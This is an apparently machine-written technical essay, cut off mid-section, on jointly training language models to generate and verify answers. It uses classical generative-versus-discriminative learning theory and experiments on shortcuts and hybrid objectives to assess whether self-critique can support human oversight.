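# Training language models to generate and to verify: what generative and discriminative learning theory implies for self-critique as oversight

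## Generators, verifiers and the case for training them together

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. On a question that has a right answer, the same model can act as a *generator*, which answers a prompt, or as a *verifier*, which reads a prompt and a finished answer and judges whether the answer is correct. In self-verification the model judges its own answers, and in self-critique it also states in words what is wrong, so that someone else can use the verdict.

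Developers have mostly trained models to generate answers. *Joint training* adjusts one set of weights (the numbers a model learns) to both generate and verify them. In related work, statisticians have long compared learners that model how data arise with learners that model only the label, and have studied mixtures of the two. Joint training also interests people who oversee AI systems, because they cannot check every answer a model gives, and a model that reliably pointed out its own mistakes would show them where to look.

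### How a language model assigns probability to text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a score $z_i$ for every token $i$ in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p(\text{token } i) = \frac{\exp(z_i/\gamma)}{\sum_k \exp(z_k/\gamma)}$$

The temperature $\gamma$ controls how random the choice is. At high temperatures unlikely tokens turn up more often, and at zero the model always picks the top-scoring one. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, as Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, write it:

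$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights and $T$ for the number of tokens. A three-token answer whose tokens have probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has probability 0.36. Because the model draws tokens at random from these distributions, the same prompt can yield different answers.

This number measures how likely the model is to write the answer. It can be high even when the answer is wrong, if the mistake is a common one.

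### Pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Pretraining adjusts the weights to make a large body of existing text as probable as possible, by minimising the average of $-\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$ over that text. The result is a *base model*, which continues documents and has no particular tendency to answer questions. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the base version of Llama 3.1 405B was given the opening words of a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It supplied George W. Bush's name, then continued with fragments of web text about gambling law and plant breeding. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

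Supervised fine-tuning is the usual next step. It applies the pretraining loss to example prompts paired with good responses. Developers normally mask the prompt, so only the response tokens count towards the loss. The model thus learns to imitate the whole response given the prompt, including tokens that don't affect whether the answer is right.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs no target text. The model samples its own answers, a program checks each one, and training raises the probability of answers that pass. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name for a final training stage after supervised fine-tuning and tuning on people's preferences. Preference tuning often uses a second, learned model to score responses, whereas this method uses a fixed rule. For arithmetic word problems, the rule can be a single line of code. The one in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive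 Models with Attention* (2026) extracts the final number and gives a reward of 1 if it equals the reference answer and 0 otherwise. For programming tasks, the rule can be a set of unit tests. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the method as the dominant way to train reasoning models after pretraining. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used only about 5% of the computing for its R1 model on training after pretraining, by Lambert's account, and the share that reinforcement learning takes at leading developers has grown since.

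Most implementations compare several answers to the same question. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, give the standard formula. If answer $j$ earns reward $r_j$, and the group of sampled answers has mean reward $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, then the *advantage* of that answer is

$$A_j = \frac{r_j - \mu}{\sigma}$$

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative one less so. When every answer in the group passes, or every answer fails, all the advantages are zero and the question teaches nothing. Many developers therefore select problems that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time.

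### One question, four answers

Suppose a model is asked how much change a customer is due after buying four notebooks at 3 dollars each and a pen at 2 dollars with a 20-dollar note. The reference answer is 6. The model samples the four answers below and then, as a verifier, gives each a score between 0 and 1. The answers and scores are illustrative.

| Answer | Working | Result | Reward | Advantage | Verifier's score |
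|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 × 3 = 12; 12 + 2 = 14; 20 − 14 = 6 | 6 | 1 | +1 | 0.95 |
| B | 4 × 3 = 12; 20 − 12 = 8 | 8 | 0 | −1 | 0.70 |
| C | 3 + 2 = 5; 4 × 5 = 20; 20 − 20 = 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0.10 |
| D | 4 + 2 = 6 | 6 | 1 | +1 | 0.60 |

The rewards have mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5, which is why the advantages are plus and minus 1. Training on these advantages would make answers like A and D more probable. Answer D makes no sense, because it adds a number of notebooks to the price of a pen, but it reaches 6 and earns the full reward. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) point out that flawed logic can reach the right result, which they call a basic limit of rewards for final answers. They add that such rewards don't work for proofs, which may have no final number to compare.

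The last column shows the same model's scores as a verifier. One way to get such a score is to show the model the question and the answer, ask whether the answer is correct, and take the probability it assigns to "Yes". With a cut-off at 0.5, this verifier accepts A, B and D and rejects C. Two rates describe its performance. The *true positive rate* is the share of correct answers that it accepts, here two out of two if the automatic check decides what counts as correct. The *true negative rate* is the share of wrong answers that it rejects, here one out of two. Both rates are needed because a verifier that accepted everything would have a perfect true positive rate but catch no errors. The model judges three of the four answers correctly but solved the problem in only two of its four attempts. The *generation-verification gap* is the difference between how well a model judges answers and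 how well it produces them, here 25 percentage points.

Now suppose the model must examine answer B in writing before giving a verdict. It might write, "The second step subtracts only the notebooks. The pen adds 2 dollars, so the purchase costs 14 and the change is 6. Incorrect." After this critique, the probability of "Yes" could fall from 0.70 to 0.05. Zhang and colleagues show a real example, in which a solution about the price of streaming subscriptions overlooked the word "each" in the problem. A verifier that outputs only a number gave the wrong solution a score of 0.999, while one that first wrote out its reasoning gave it 0.0015, averaged over repeated attempts. The written critique also lets an overseer confirm in seconds that answer B omits the pen.

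### Generative and discriminative learners

Sorting answers into correct and wrong is a classification problem, and statisticians have two broad ways to train a classifier. Ng and Jordan (2001), in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, wrote the best-known comparison of them. On Ng and Jordan's definition, a *generative learner* models the joint distribution of inputs and labels. In practice it often learns how common each label is and what inputs look like under each label, and then classifies a new input through Bayes' rule:

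$$p(\text{label} \mid \text{input}) = \frac{p(\text{input} \mid \text{label})\, p(\text{label})}{\sum_{\text{label}'} p(\text{input} \mid \text{label}')\, p(\text{label}')}$$

A *discriminative learner* skips the model of the inputs. It fits $p(\text{label} \mid \text{input})$ directly, or simply a rule that maps inputs to labels.

Generative and discriminative learners can share the same family of models and differ only in what they are fitted to optimise. Ng and Jordan's example is naive Bayes and logistic regression. Naive Bayes counts how often each feature occurs within each class and treats the features as independent once the class is known. Logistic regression chooses the feature weights that best predict the labels. In the setting they analyse, both produce a linear boundary between the classes, though usually a different one. In brief, they show that the discriminative learner has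 the lower *asymptotic error* (the error a learner approaches as its training data grow without limit), while the generative learner may need far fewer examples to come close to its own, higher limit. A learner's *sample complexity* is the number of examples it needs to come within a set distance of its limit.

Verification fits this scheme, with a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ as the input and "correct" or "wrong" as the label $c$. A discriminative learner fits $p(c \mid x, y)$. A generative learner would fit $p(x, y \mid c)$, in effect one model of correct prompt-answer pairs and another of wrong ones, and would check which of the two gives answer B the higher probability.

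A language model can be a generative learner in this sense. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, built text classifiers this way. They replaced the usual start-of-text marker with a token for the text's class and trained the model to predict the rest. To classify a new text, they ran the model once with each class token and chose the class that made the text most probable. A verifier of this kind would process each answer twice, once after a "correct" token and once after a "wrong" token.

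### What a "generative verifier" learns

Language model researchers use the word "generative" differently, which causes a good deal of confusion. A *scalar-head verifier*, which many papers call a discriminative verifier, is a language model with an added output layer that gives a score. A *generative verifier* gives its verdict as text, sometimes after a written critique. Zhang et al. and Chen et al. both distinguish the two by the form of their output.

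Classical theory draws it according to which distribution the learner fits. Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Generative or Discriminative?*, start from a factorisation that carries over to verification directly:

$$\log p(x, y, c) = \log p(x, y) + \log p(c \mid x, y)$$

A learner that fits the whole left-hand side is generative. Generative verifiers are usually trained with the verdict placed after the prompt and the answer, and with only the verdict counted in the loss. The loss therefore omits $\log p(x, y)$ and keeps only the term for the label given the answer. This makes a generative verifier a discriminative learner in the classical sense, like a verifier with a scalar head. Adding a critique does not change this, because the model learns to produce the critique *given* the answer. If the loss also counted the prompt and the answer, it would include $\log p(x, y)$, and the learner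 would fit the joint distribution. Kasa and colleagues call text classifiers that put the label last "pseudo-generative" because, unlike traditional generative classifiers, they do not strictly model the text given the label.

The generator is closer to the classical idea but covers only part of it. Fine-tuning on correct answers teaches a model $p(y \mid x, c = \text{correct})$, the distribution of correct answers to a question. Bayes' rule also requires the distribution of wrong answers and how common wrong answers are. Some methods nonetheless turn the probability that a language model assigns to an answer into a score for it, called an *implicit reward*.

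A theorem about naive Bayes therefore does not apply to a generative verifier just because both are called "generative". If the classical comparison between generative and discriminative learning has a counterpart in joint training, it is between learning to produce answers and learning to label them.

### The case for joint training

Joint training is easy to set up wherever an automatic check exists. Pan, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *FABSVer*, write the usual objective as a sum of two rewards:

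$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y}\Big[\, r_{\text{gen}}(y, y^*) + \mathbb{E}_{v}\big[\, r_{\text{ver}}(v, y, y^*) \,\big] \Big]$$

The model draws an answer $y$ and then a verdict $v$ on it. The first reward is 1 if the answer matches the reference $y^*$, and the second is 1 if the verdict agrees with the check's result. Nobody has to label anything by hand, because the check that grades the answer also supplies the right verdict. In the notebook problem, the four sampled answers also serve as four verification exercises. If the check passes answer D, it will also train the verifier to accept D.

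The argument that this objective leads to better oversight has six premises. Premises 1 and 2 come from statistics and give a general reason to think the two tasks should be trained together. Premises 3 to 6 are claims about language models and the people who rely on them.

1. *Generative and discriminative learning have complementary strengths.* One gets close to its best performance on few examples, and the other does better once examples are plentiful. If something similar holds for producing and judging answers, each kind of training could supply what the other lacks.

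2. *A combined objective can beat both.* Complementary strengths are of little use if a learner has to choose between them. The hope is that a *hybrid objective*, with a generative and a discriminative part, keeps most of both. Kasa and colleagues liken fitting a joint distribution to learning two related tasks, which tends to go well when the model is large enough for both and forces a trade-off when it is not.

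3. *Learning to generate does not by itself supply verification.* Pan and colleagues motivate their work with the observation that models fresh from reinforcement learning on final answers often judge their own wrong solutions to be correct. Shao and colleagues make the same complaint about proofs. If good generators became good verifiers without further help, there would be no need to train for verification at all.

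4. *Adding verification to training yields accurate verdicts without costing generation.* The two rewards compete for the same weights and the same computing budget. A developer is unlikely to adopt a method that makes a model better at spotting mistakes and noticeably worse at solving problems.

5. *The accuracy holds on the model's own errors.* Answer B is the difficult case, because the weights that left out the pen must also detect that it is missing. Shao and colleagues designed their reward with this in mind, so that a model earns more by acknowledging a flaw in its proof than by declaring the flawed proof sound.

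6. *An overseer can therefore rely on the model's critiques.* Pan and colleagues suggest that self-verification can help users decide when to trust an output. For a critique to do that job, the verdict has to be right, the fault it names has to be the real one, and the overseer has to be able to act on it without solving the whole problem again.

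## How generative and discriminative classifiers compare in sample efficiency and bias

According to Premise 1, generative learning does better with few examples and discriminative learning does better with many. This is true of only some pairs of classifiers, and depends largely on the generative learner's assumptions about its inputs.

Before 2001, most researchers saw little reason to use generative classifiers. Vladimir Vapnik, a founder of statistical learning theory, advised people to solve a classification problem directly and never to solve a more general problem first. A generative learner solves a more general problem because it also models details of the inputs that have no bearing on the label. Ng and Jordan tested whether Vapnik's advice was right.

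### A matched pair of classifiers

Naive Bayes and logistic regression form what Ng and Jordan call a *generative-discriminative pair*, two learners that fit the same family of models in different ways. The generative learner picks the model that makes the training inputs and labels jointly most probable. The discriminative learner picks the model that makes the labels most probable given the inputs, or the one that makes the fewest mistakes on the training set.

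Suppose a verifier works from $n$ yes-or-no features of an answer, such as whether the solution states its units. Let $f_i$ be 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 if not, and let the label $c$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Naive Bayes computes the score

$$s_{\text{gen}}(f) = \log\frac{\hat p(c=1)}{\hat p(c=0)} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\frac{\hat p(f_i \mid c=1)}{\hat p(f_i \mid c=0)}$$

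and predicts "correct" if the score is positive. Every probability in the formula is a frequency from the training set. For example, $\hat p(f_i = 1 \mid c = 1)$ is the share of correct answers that have feature $i$. In practice people add a small constant to each count, so that a feature that never occurred in one class doesn't produce a probability of zero. The sum treats each feature as a separate piece of evidence, which is legitimate only if the features are independent within each class.

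Logistic regression uses

$$p(c = 1 \mid f) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-s_{\text{dis}}(f))}, \qquad s_{\text{dis}}(f) = b + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i f_i$$

and also predicts "correct" when its score is positive. It chooses the constant $b$ and all the weights $w_i$ together, to suit the labels. Since each $f_i$ takes only two values, each term in the naive Bayes sum also amounts to a constant plus a weight times $f_i$, which is why both boundaries are linear. Logistic regression does not need independent features. It does have an assumption of its own, as *Discriminative classification with generative features* (2025) points out, namely that the log odds follow a formula of a fixed form.

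### Why logistic regression is never worse in the limit

Ng and Jordan's first proposition compares the two methods with unlimited data. The error of the discriminative learner then approaches the lowest error that any linear classifier can achieve. Naive Bayes also settles on some linear classifier, and no linear classifier can beat the best one. If $\varepsilon$ stands for the error rate on new examples,

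$$\varepsilon(h_{\text{dis},\infty}) \le \varepsilon(h_{\text{gen},\infty})$$

The inequality allows a tie. It also applies to a learner that directly minimises the number of training mistakes, whereas ordinary logistic regression maximises the probability of the labels. Ng and Jordan treat logistic regression as a practical approximation to minimising mistakes. When no linear score gives the right probabilities, the two methods can produce different classifiers, because the fit that makes the labels most probable may not make the fewest errors.

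Their second proposition says how fast the discriminative learner gets there. With $m$ training examples, with high probability,

$$\varepsilon(h_{\text{dis}}) \le \varepsilon(h_{\text{dis},\infty}) + O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{n}{m}\log\frac{m}{n}}\right)$$

The notation $O(\cdot)$ means "at most a constant multiple of". The last term depends only on the ratio of the number of examples $m$ to the number of features $n$, so $m$ has to grow in proportion to $n$ to keep the term below a fixed level. A linear classifier with $n$ weights can fit almost any labelling of about $n$ examples, so a training set of that size isn't enough to distinguish a real pattern from an accidental one. In the worst case, every method of choosing among all linear classifiers needs at least on the order of $n$ examples.

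### Why naive Bayes can learn from fewer examples

Naive Bayes has about as many parameters as logistic regression, but it estimates each one separately, by counting. The chance that any one frequency is off by more than a set amount falls exponentially as examples accumulate. There are $2n$ such frequencies, one for each feature in each class, and the chance that at least one is off by that much is at most the sum of the individual chances. That sum grows only in proportion to $n$, so about $\log n$ examples are enough to bring all the estimates close to their final values.

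The number of examples a learner needs grows slowly with the number of features. By a standard bound on sampling error, a learner with 100 features needs about 450 examples of each class to have 95% confidence that every frequency is within 0.1 of its true value. With 10,000 features, it needs about 680.

Accurate parameters do not guarantee accurate predictions, however. The score adds up $n + 1$ terms, each of which can be off by something on the order of $\sqrt{(\log n)/m}$, and if the errors all point the same way, the total can be off by $n$ times as much. This can change a prediction only when the score that naive Bayes would compute with unlimited data lies close to zero. Ng and Jordan's Theorem 4 puts this as

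$$\varepsilon(h_{\text{gen}}) \le \varepsilon(h_{\text{gen},\infty}) + G\!\left(O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log n}{m}}\right)\right)$$

where $G(\tau)$ is the probability that the final score of a random example is on the correct side of zero, but by no more than $\tau n$. The theorem also assumes that neither class is very rare and that no feature is almost always present or almost always absent within a class.

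The extra condition is that few examples have scores near zero. Ng and Jordan show when to expect this. If a fixed share of the features differ in frequency between the classes by at least some fixed amount, the average score grows in proportion to the number of features $n$. The spread of the scores must also grow more slowly than the average. With independent features, the spread grows only as $\sqrt n$, so with a hundred times as many features, the average score is a hundred times further from zero but the spread is only ten times wider. Strongly dependent features can make the spread grow as fast as the average, in which case the argument fails. When the condition holds, naive Bayes comes close to its asymptotic error after on the order of $\log n$ examples.

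Together these results predict that naive Bayes will do better on small training sets, because its error is already near its limit, and that logistic regression will overtake it as the data grow. Ng and Jordan tested this on 15 datasets from a public repository at UC Irvine, eight with continuous features and seven with discrete ones. The tasks included recognizing handwritten digits and predicting whether house prices in an area were above the median. For each training-set size, they averaged the error over 1,000 random splits into training and test data. The results mostly matched the prediction. In a few cases logistic regression never caught up, which Ng and Jordan attributed to the datasets being too small.

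### How repeated evidence misleads naive Bayes

Naive Bayes has the higher error limit because of *misspecification*, meaning the true distribution lies outside the family of models the learner can fit. An invented example shows how large the effect can be.

Suppose correct and wrong answers are equally common, and a verifier looks at two independent clues. Clue A, a whole-number result, appears in two thirds of correct answers and one third of wrong ones, so it favours "correct" by 2 to 1. Clue B, a quantity in the question that the solution never uses, appears in a quarter of correct answers and three quarters of wrong ones, so it favours "wrong" by 3 to 1. If an answer has both clues, the odds that it is correct are 2 × 1/3 = 2/3, a probability of 40%, so the verifier should judge it wrong.

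Now suppose the developer has recorded clue A three times, as "whole number", "no decimal point" and "no fraction". The three features always agree, but naive Bayes counts them as three independent pieces of evidence. It computes odds of 2 × 2 × 2 × 1/3 = 8/3, or a probability of 73%, and accepts the answer. The table gives the odds of "correct" for every combination of clues.

| Clues present | True odds | Odds from naive Bayes with three copies of A |
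|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2/3 | 8/3 |
| A only | 6 | 24 |
| B only | 1/6 | 1/24 |
| Neither | 3/2 | 3/8 |

The best rule here is to go by clue B alone, which gives the wrong verdict 25% of the time. Because clue A is repeated, it outweighs B in naive Bayes, which in effect goes by A alone and is wrong 33% of the time. More data cannot help, because the frequencies naive Bayes uses are already right and the error comes from how it combines them.

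Logistic regression can avoid the mistake by giving each copy of A a third of the weight that a single copy would get. Lecture slides from the University of Wisconsin–Madison use redundant features to make the same point about learned weights. Naive Bayes could also represent this rule if its parameters departed from the observed frequencies, but its fitting method sets them to match those frequencies. *Markov Property in Generative Classifiers* (2018) credits Domingos and Pazzani with showing in 1997 that naive Bayes can miss the best rule even when it can represent that rule.

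Double counting does not always change the verdict. If clue B favoured "wrong" by 10 to 1, the true odds that an answer with both clues is correct would be 2/10, and naive Bayes would compute 8/10. It would still reject the answer, but would put the probability of "correct" at 44% when the true figure is 17%. That error would not matter to a user who needs only a verdict, but it would mislead someone who ranks answers by how suspicious they look.

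### When the generative model is right

If the features are independent within each class, this bias disappears. Naive Bayes and logistic regression then arrive at the same classifier given unlimited data, as the Wisconsin slides also note. The remaining question is which of the two needs less data.

Efron (1975) compared logistic regression with normal discriminant analysis rather than naive Bayes. Normal discriminant analysis fits a multivariate normal distribution (a bell curve in several dimensions) to the inputs of each class. Efron assumed that the data follow such distributions and calculated how efficiently each method uses a large sample. In cases of practical interest, logistic regression was typically between one half and two thirds as efficient, so it needs roughly 1,500 to 2,000 examples to do as well as normal discriminant analysis does with 1,000.

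In Efron's setting, modelling the inputs reduces the number of examples needed by only a constant factor, which is useful but small compared with the difference between $n$ and $\log n$. Ng and Jordan attribute the contrast to the assumptions behind each method. Efron's version estimates a full covariance matrix, which describes how every pair of features varies together. It needs the inverse of this matrix to classify, and with fewer than about $n$ examples the estimated matrix has no inverse. Naive Bayes doesn't estimate such a matrix because it assumes that features don't vary together within a class. The larger reduction in Ng and Jordan's analysis therefore comes from the independence assumption, which also causes the bias in the repeated-clue example.

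Liang and Jordan, in *An Asymptotic Analysis of Generative, Discriminative, and Pseudolikelihood Estimators*, describe the general trade-off. Modelling more of the data tends to make estimates less variable but more sensitive to errors in the model.

### Are the two regimes reliable?

The best-known criticism of the 2001 results concerns the independence assumption. Xue and Titterington (2008), in *Comment on “On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers”*, object that naive Bayes and logistic regression are poorly matched. Only naive Bayes assumes independent features, so a difference in their performance may have little to do with generative fitting itself. They recommend also comparing logistic regression with normal discriminant analysis that has a full covariance matrix, since neither method assumes independence.

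They reran all 15 datasets and made both comparisons on the eight continuous ones. The two regimes appeared on all eight when the generative learner assumed independence and on six when it used the full covariance matrix. On the seven discrete datasets, where naive Bayes was the only generative learner, the two regimes appeared on three.

Xue and Titterington used simulated data to control whether the generative learners' assumptions held. They generated 16 datasets from four kinds of distribution, each with two features and 1,000 examples. When the assumptions held, the generative learners did best at every training-set size. When the data departed strongly from the assumptions, logistic regression generally did better, especially on larger training sets, and the generative learners showed no convincing sign of approaching their limits faster. Neither case showed two clear regimes, with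 generative learners better on small training sets and logistic regression better on large ones.

A crossover can also appear between two discriminative learners. Xue and Titterington cite work by Perlich, Provost and Simonoff in which logistic regression did better on small training sets and decision trees did better on large ones. This suggests a more general explanation, that a learner with strong assumptions does well on little data because it has less to estimate, and a more flexible learner overtakes it once there is enough data to use the flexibility. Naive Bayes and logistic regression fit this pattern, as do many pairs in which neither learner is generative.

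Ng and Jordan do not seem to have published a reply, though Xue and Titterington thank Ng for correspondence about the experiments. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Ng and Jordan wrote that there "can often be" two regimes, and they had already named the full covariance matrix as a case in which the generative learner can't learn much faster. The criticism does weaken the rule of thumb that many people took from Ng and Jordan's paper. *Discriminative classification with generative features*, from December 2025, still infers from the 2001 results that naive Bayes should beat logistic regression only on small samples. The simulations show that this is too strong, because a generative learner with the right model can stay ahead at every sample size. Xue and Titterington say the choice depends on whether one has more confidence in a model of the labels given the inputs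 or in a model of the two together.

### Classifiers on top of pretrained networks

All of these experiments used small tables of hand-chosen features. Modern systems more often take their features from a large pretrained neural network and fit a simple classifier on top. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, examined whether the classical comparison still holds in this setting.

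Zheng and colleagues first extended the theory to any fixed number of classes and to logistic regression as people actually fit it, by minimising the logistic loss rather than the number of mistakes. Naive Bayes still needs on the order of $\log n$ examples, and logistic regression on the order of $n$. The result for logistic regression requires that a linear classifier on the network's features can come close to the best possible loss, which they consider plausible for well-trained networks but could not check directly. They also accept Xue and Titterington's point that, for continuous features, a fair comparison requires naive Bayes to use the same variances in every class.

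The experiments fitted both classifiers to features from seven pretrained vision networks with frozen weights. The task was to sort small photographs into 10 classes in one dataset and 100 in another. In all 14 combinations of network and dataset, naive Bayes approached its own limiting error faster. The two regimes appeared in only about half of the combinations, mostly with networks whose pretraining had used labels or captions. Fast convergence does not give naive Bayes a lead on small training sets if the error it converges to is too high.

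Zheng and colleagues suggest that supervised pretraining yields features that separate the classes better, and their measurements offer some support. The same measurements show that the theorem guarantees little about any particular dataset. In the proof, the chance that a score falls too close to zero is at most about $\alpha/(\beta^2 n)$, where $n$ is the number of features, $\beta$ reflects how far apart the classes are on an average feature, and $\alpha$ reflects how much the scores vary. For CLIP, a network trained on images with captions, they estimate $\alpha$ at 6,383 and $\beta$ at 0.203. The bound then drops below 100% only with more than 150,000 features, far more than the network supplies. Zheng and colleagues note that such constants leave the growth rates unchanged but can affect performance at a given data size. The faster convergence of naive Bayes in practice is therefore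 an experimental finding that agrees with the theory but that the theory alone would not have guaranteed.

### Transformer text classifiers

Language models are transformers, a type of neural network that does not treat words as independent. The source of naive Bayes' speed is therefore missing, and it is an open matter whether a generative transformer should still learn from fewer examples. Kasa and colleagues tested this on nine text datasets, most of them about sentiment, with the rest on topics such as news categories and hate speech. They compared five ways to build a classifier:

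- an *encoder*, the discriminative learner, which processes the whole text and outputs a label through an added layer;
- a *label-first* language model, which predicts the text given the label and is generative in the classical sense;
- a *label-last* language model, which predicts the text and then the label;
- a *masked* language model, which fills in hidden words and, at test time, a hidden label;
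- a *diffusion* model, which learns to rebuild text and label from a progressively masked copy.

The experiments covered three sizes of each type of classifier and seven amounts of training data, from 128 examples to the full dataset. Repeating each run with three random seeds brought the total to 2,835 runs, all of which started from random weights. The score was weighted F1, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms in each class.

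| Model size | With little data | With the full data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | All close to chance | Encoder best |
| 6 layers | Diffusion best | Encoder ahead of diffusion |
| 12 layers | Label-first and diffusion ahead of encoder | Masked model best |

The two regimes are thus absent in the smallest models and present at six layers, at least between the encoder and the diffusion model. At 12 layers, the generative models again lead on small datasets and their lead shrinks as the data grow, but the masked model eventually wins instead of the discriminative encoder. Kasa and colleagues think the masked model benefits from learning about the text and the label at the same time, an idea that also motivates hybrid objectives. Part of its lead could also come from longer training. The masked models went through the data 200 times and the encoders 30 times, because filling in masked words takes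 longer to learn.

With little data, the label-last model generally did worse than the label-first model and its results varied more from run to run, but with plenty of data it did better. In Kasa and colleagues' results, the models with the small-data advantage were those that learn the text given the label. Generative verifiers don't learn this, so there is no reason to expect them to have the same advantage.

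Kasa and colleagues left pretrained models for later work, which limits what their results imply for language models that check answers. These models have already learned a great deal about the structure of text before they are trained on any verdicts. A pretrained discriminative verifier may therefore avoid much of the disadvantage that an encoder with random weights has when trained on 128 examples.

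### Shortcut features

Recent interest in generative classifiers comes as much from concern about *shortcuts* as from sample efficiency. A shortcut is a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but has no real connection to it. If most correct solutions in a training set were neatly formatted, a verifier could score well by rewarding neat formatting, and it would then accept wrong solutions that are neatly formatted.

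Li and colleagues argue that discriminative training encourages classifiers to rely on shortcuts. Once a shortcut lets the classifier label most examples confidently, the loss on those examples is almost zero, so the model learns almost nothing more from them. A generative classifier has to predict the whole input, so it keeps learning from every example. On a dataset of online comments, Li and colleagues found that the training signal from examples that fitted the shortcut shrank quickly for the discriminative model but not for the generative one.

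They compared the two approaches on five benchmarks, four with images and one with text. Each includes test cases where a pattern from the training data does not hold. In one benchmark, most photographs of waterbirds have water in the background, and the hard cases are waterbirds on land and land birds on water. The generative classifier got 79.4% right on the worst-performing group in this benchmark, compared with 32.2% for standard discriminative training. It also beat every discriminative method on the hard cases of the other four benchmarks, though it led the best of them by half a percentage point on a test of hair colour in portraits.

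In the text benchmark, classifiers judge whether an online comment is toxic, and the shortcut is whether the comment mentions particular groups of people. On the worst-performing group, the generative classifier scored 61.4% and standard discriminative training scored 53.3%. On ordinary test comments, the generative classifier scored 79.8% and the discriminative one scored 90.6%. Choosing the generative classifier would therefore gain about eight points of accuracy in the hardest cases and lose almost eleven overall.

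A simulation by Li and colleagues helps explain when the trade is worth making. They built data with one reliable feature, one shortcut that agreed with the label 90% of the time and 1,024 features of pure noise. Normal discriminant analysis put almost no weight on the shortcut after only 16 examples, while logistic regression relied on it until it was trained on thousands. When they made the reliable feature four times as variable, normal discriminant analysis became the worse method on both ordinary and hard cases. A generative learner favours the features that vary least within a class, which helps when those are also the features that matter and hurts otherwise.

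A classifier that resists shortcuts can still be vulnerable to other disturbances. Kasa and colleagues deleted random words from test texts until performance fell by 10%. At 12 layers, this took deleting an average of 51.1% of the words for the encoder, but only 37.8% for the label-first model. For the diffusion model, which is trained on damaged text, it took 54.4%.

Another experiment by Li and colleagues is especially relevant to language models that judge answers. They trained three models with the same architecture on the toxicity data to test whether learning to predict text is enough to keep a classifier from relying on shortcuts, or whether it must learn to predict the text *given the label*.

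| What the model learned to predict | Ordinary comments | Worst-performing group |
|---|---|---|
| The label, given the text | 91.4% | 35.7% |
| The text, then the label | 91.7% | 35.4% |
| The text, given the label | 79.8% | 61.4% |

Learning to predict the text as well as the label made almost no difference. Only the model that learned a separate distribution of text for each label did better in the hard cases. According to *Same Text, Different Prediction* (October 2026), a study of text classifiers, label-last classifiers have become common with pretrained language models. A verifier with the protection that Li and colleagues found would have to learn, word by word, what both correct and wrong answers look like. The usual form of joint training does not teach this, because the generator learns to produce answers that pass the check and the verifier learns only the verdict.

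## Objectives that combine generative and discriminative training

According to Premise 2, an objective that combines a generative and a discriminative part can beat either part alone. Experiments with small classifiers mostly support this when labels are few and the generative model is somewhat wrong. The evidence is weaker for language models, because their joint training lacks several features the classical argument relies on.

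### A weighted sum

In this section, $x$ stands for everything the classifier sees, which for a verifier is the prompt together with the answer, and $c$ is the label. Take a model $p(x, c \mid \theta)$ with parameters $\theta$. Generative training maximises $L_G$. Discriminative training maximises $L_D$, which uses the label probabilities that follow from the same model through Bayes' rule:

$$L_G(\theta) = \prod_n p(x_n, c_n \mid \theta), \qquad L_D(\theta) = \prod_n p(c_n \mid x_n, \theta)$$

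The simplest hybrid maximises a weighted sum of the logarithms, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

$$\alpha \ln L_D(\theta) + (1-\alpha) \ln L_G(\theta)$$

Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives generative training and $\alpha = 1$ gives discriminative training. Because $p(x, c)$ equals $p(c \mid x)$ times $p(x)$, the sum can also take the form

$$\ln L_D(\theta) + (1-\alpha) \sum_n \ln p(x_n \mid \theta)$$

The labels therefore have full weight at every setting, and $\alpha$ controls only how much $\theta$ must also fit the inputs. In the repeated-clue example, purely generative training gives each of the three copies of clue A its full weight, while purely discriminative training can reduce each to a third of that. At intermediate settings, the weights are a compromise between matching the observed frequencies, which fits the inputs, and predicting the labels as well as possible.

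Bouchard (2007), in *Bias-variance tradeoff in hybrid generative-discriminative models*, explains that an intermediate setting might do best because adding a little of the generative model's bias can make a hybrid's estimates steadier. The Signal Processing and Speech Communication Laboratory (2018) at Graz University of Technology found that an intermediate setting did best on images of handwritten digits. Near the discriminative end, its model had a low error on the training images but a high error on new ones. Near the generative end, both errors were high.

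Liang, Bach and colleagues (2009), in *Asymptotically Optimal Regularization in Smooth Parametric Models*, calculated how much weight the generative part should get when the training set is large. Its share should shrink in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of training examples, so that the whole generative term counts for as much as a fixed number of examples, $\lambda$, however large $n$ is. They computed the best $\lambda$ for a simulated problem with five yes-or-no features, using naive Bayes as the generative part. To control how wrong naive Bayes was, they forced all five features to agree in some share of the examples.

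| Share of examples with forced agreement | Best $\lambda$ |
|---|---|
| 0% | No upper limit |
| 5% | 310 |
| 50% | 230 |

When naive Bayes is exactly right, the best weight for the generative term is unlimited, and it falls as naive Bayes becomes more wrong. But the improvement over purely discriminative training was about 17 times larger when 50% of examples violated the naive Bayes assumptions than when 5% did, because the generative term stabilized the estimates more. A generative model can therefore be worth including even when its assumptions often fail, provided its weight is right. The best weight depends on the true distribution, so in practice people have to estimate it.

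### Fitting some parameters each way

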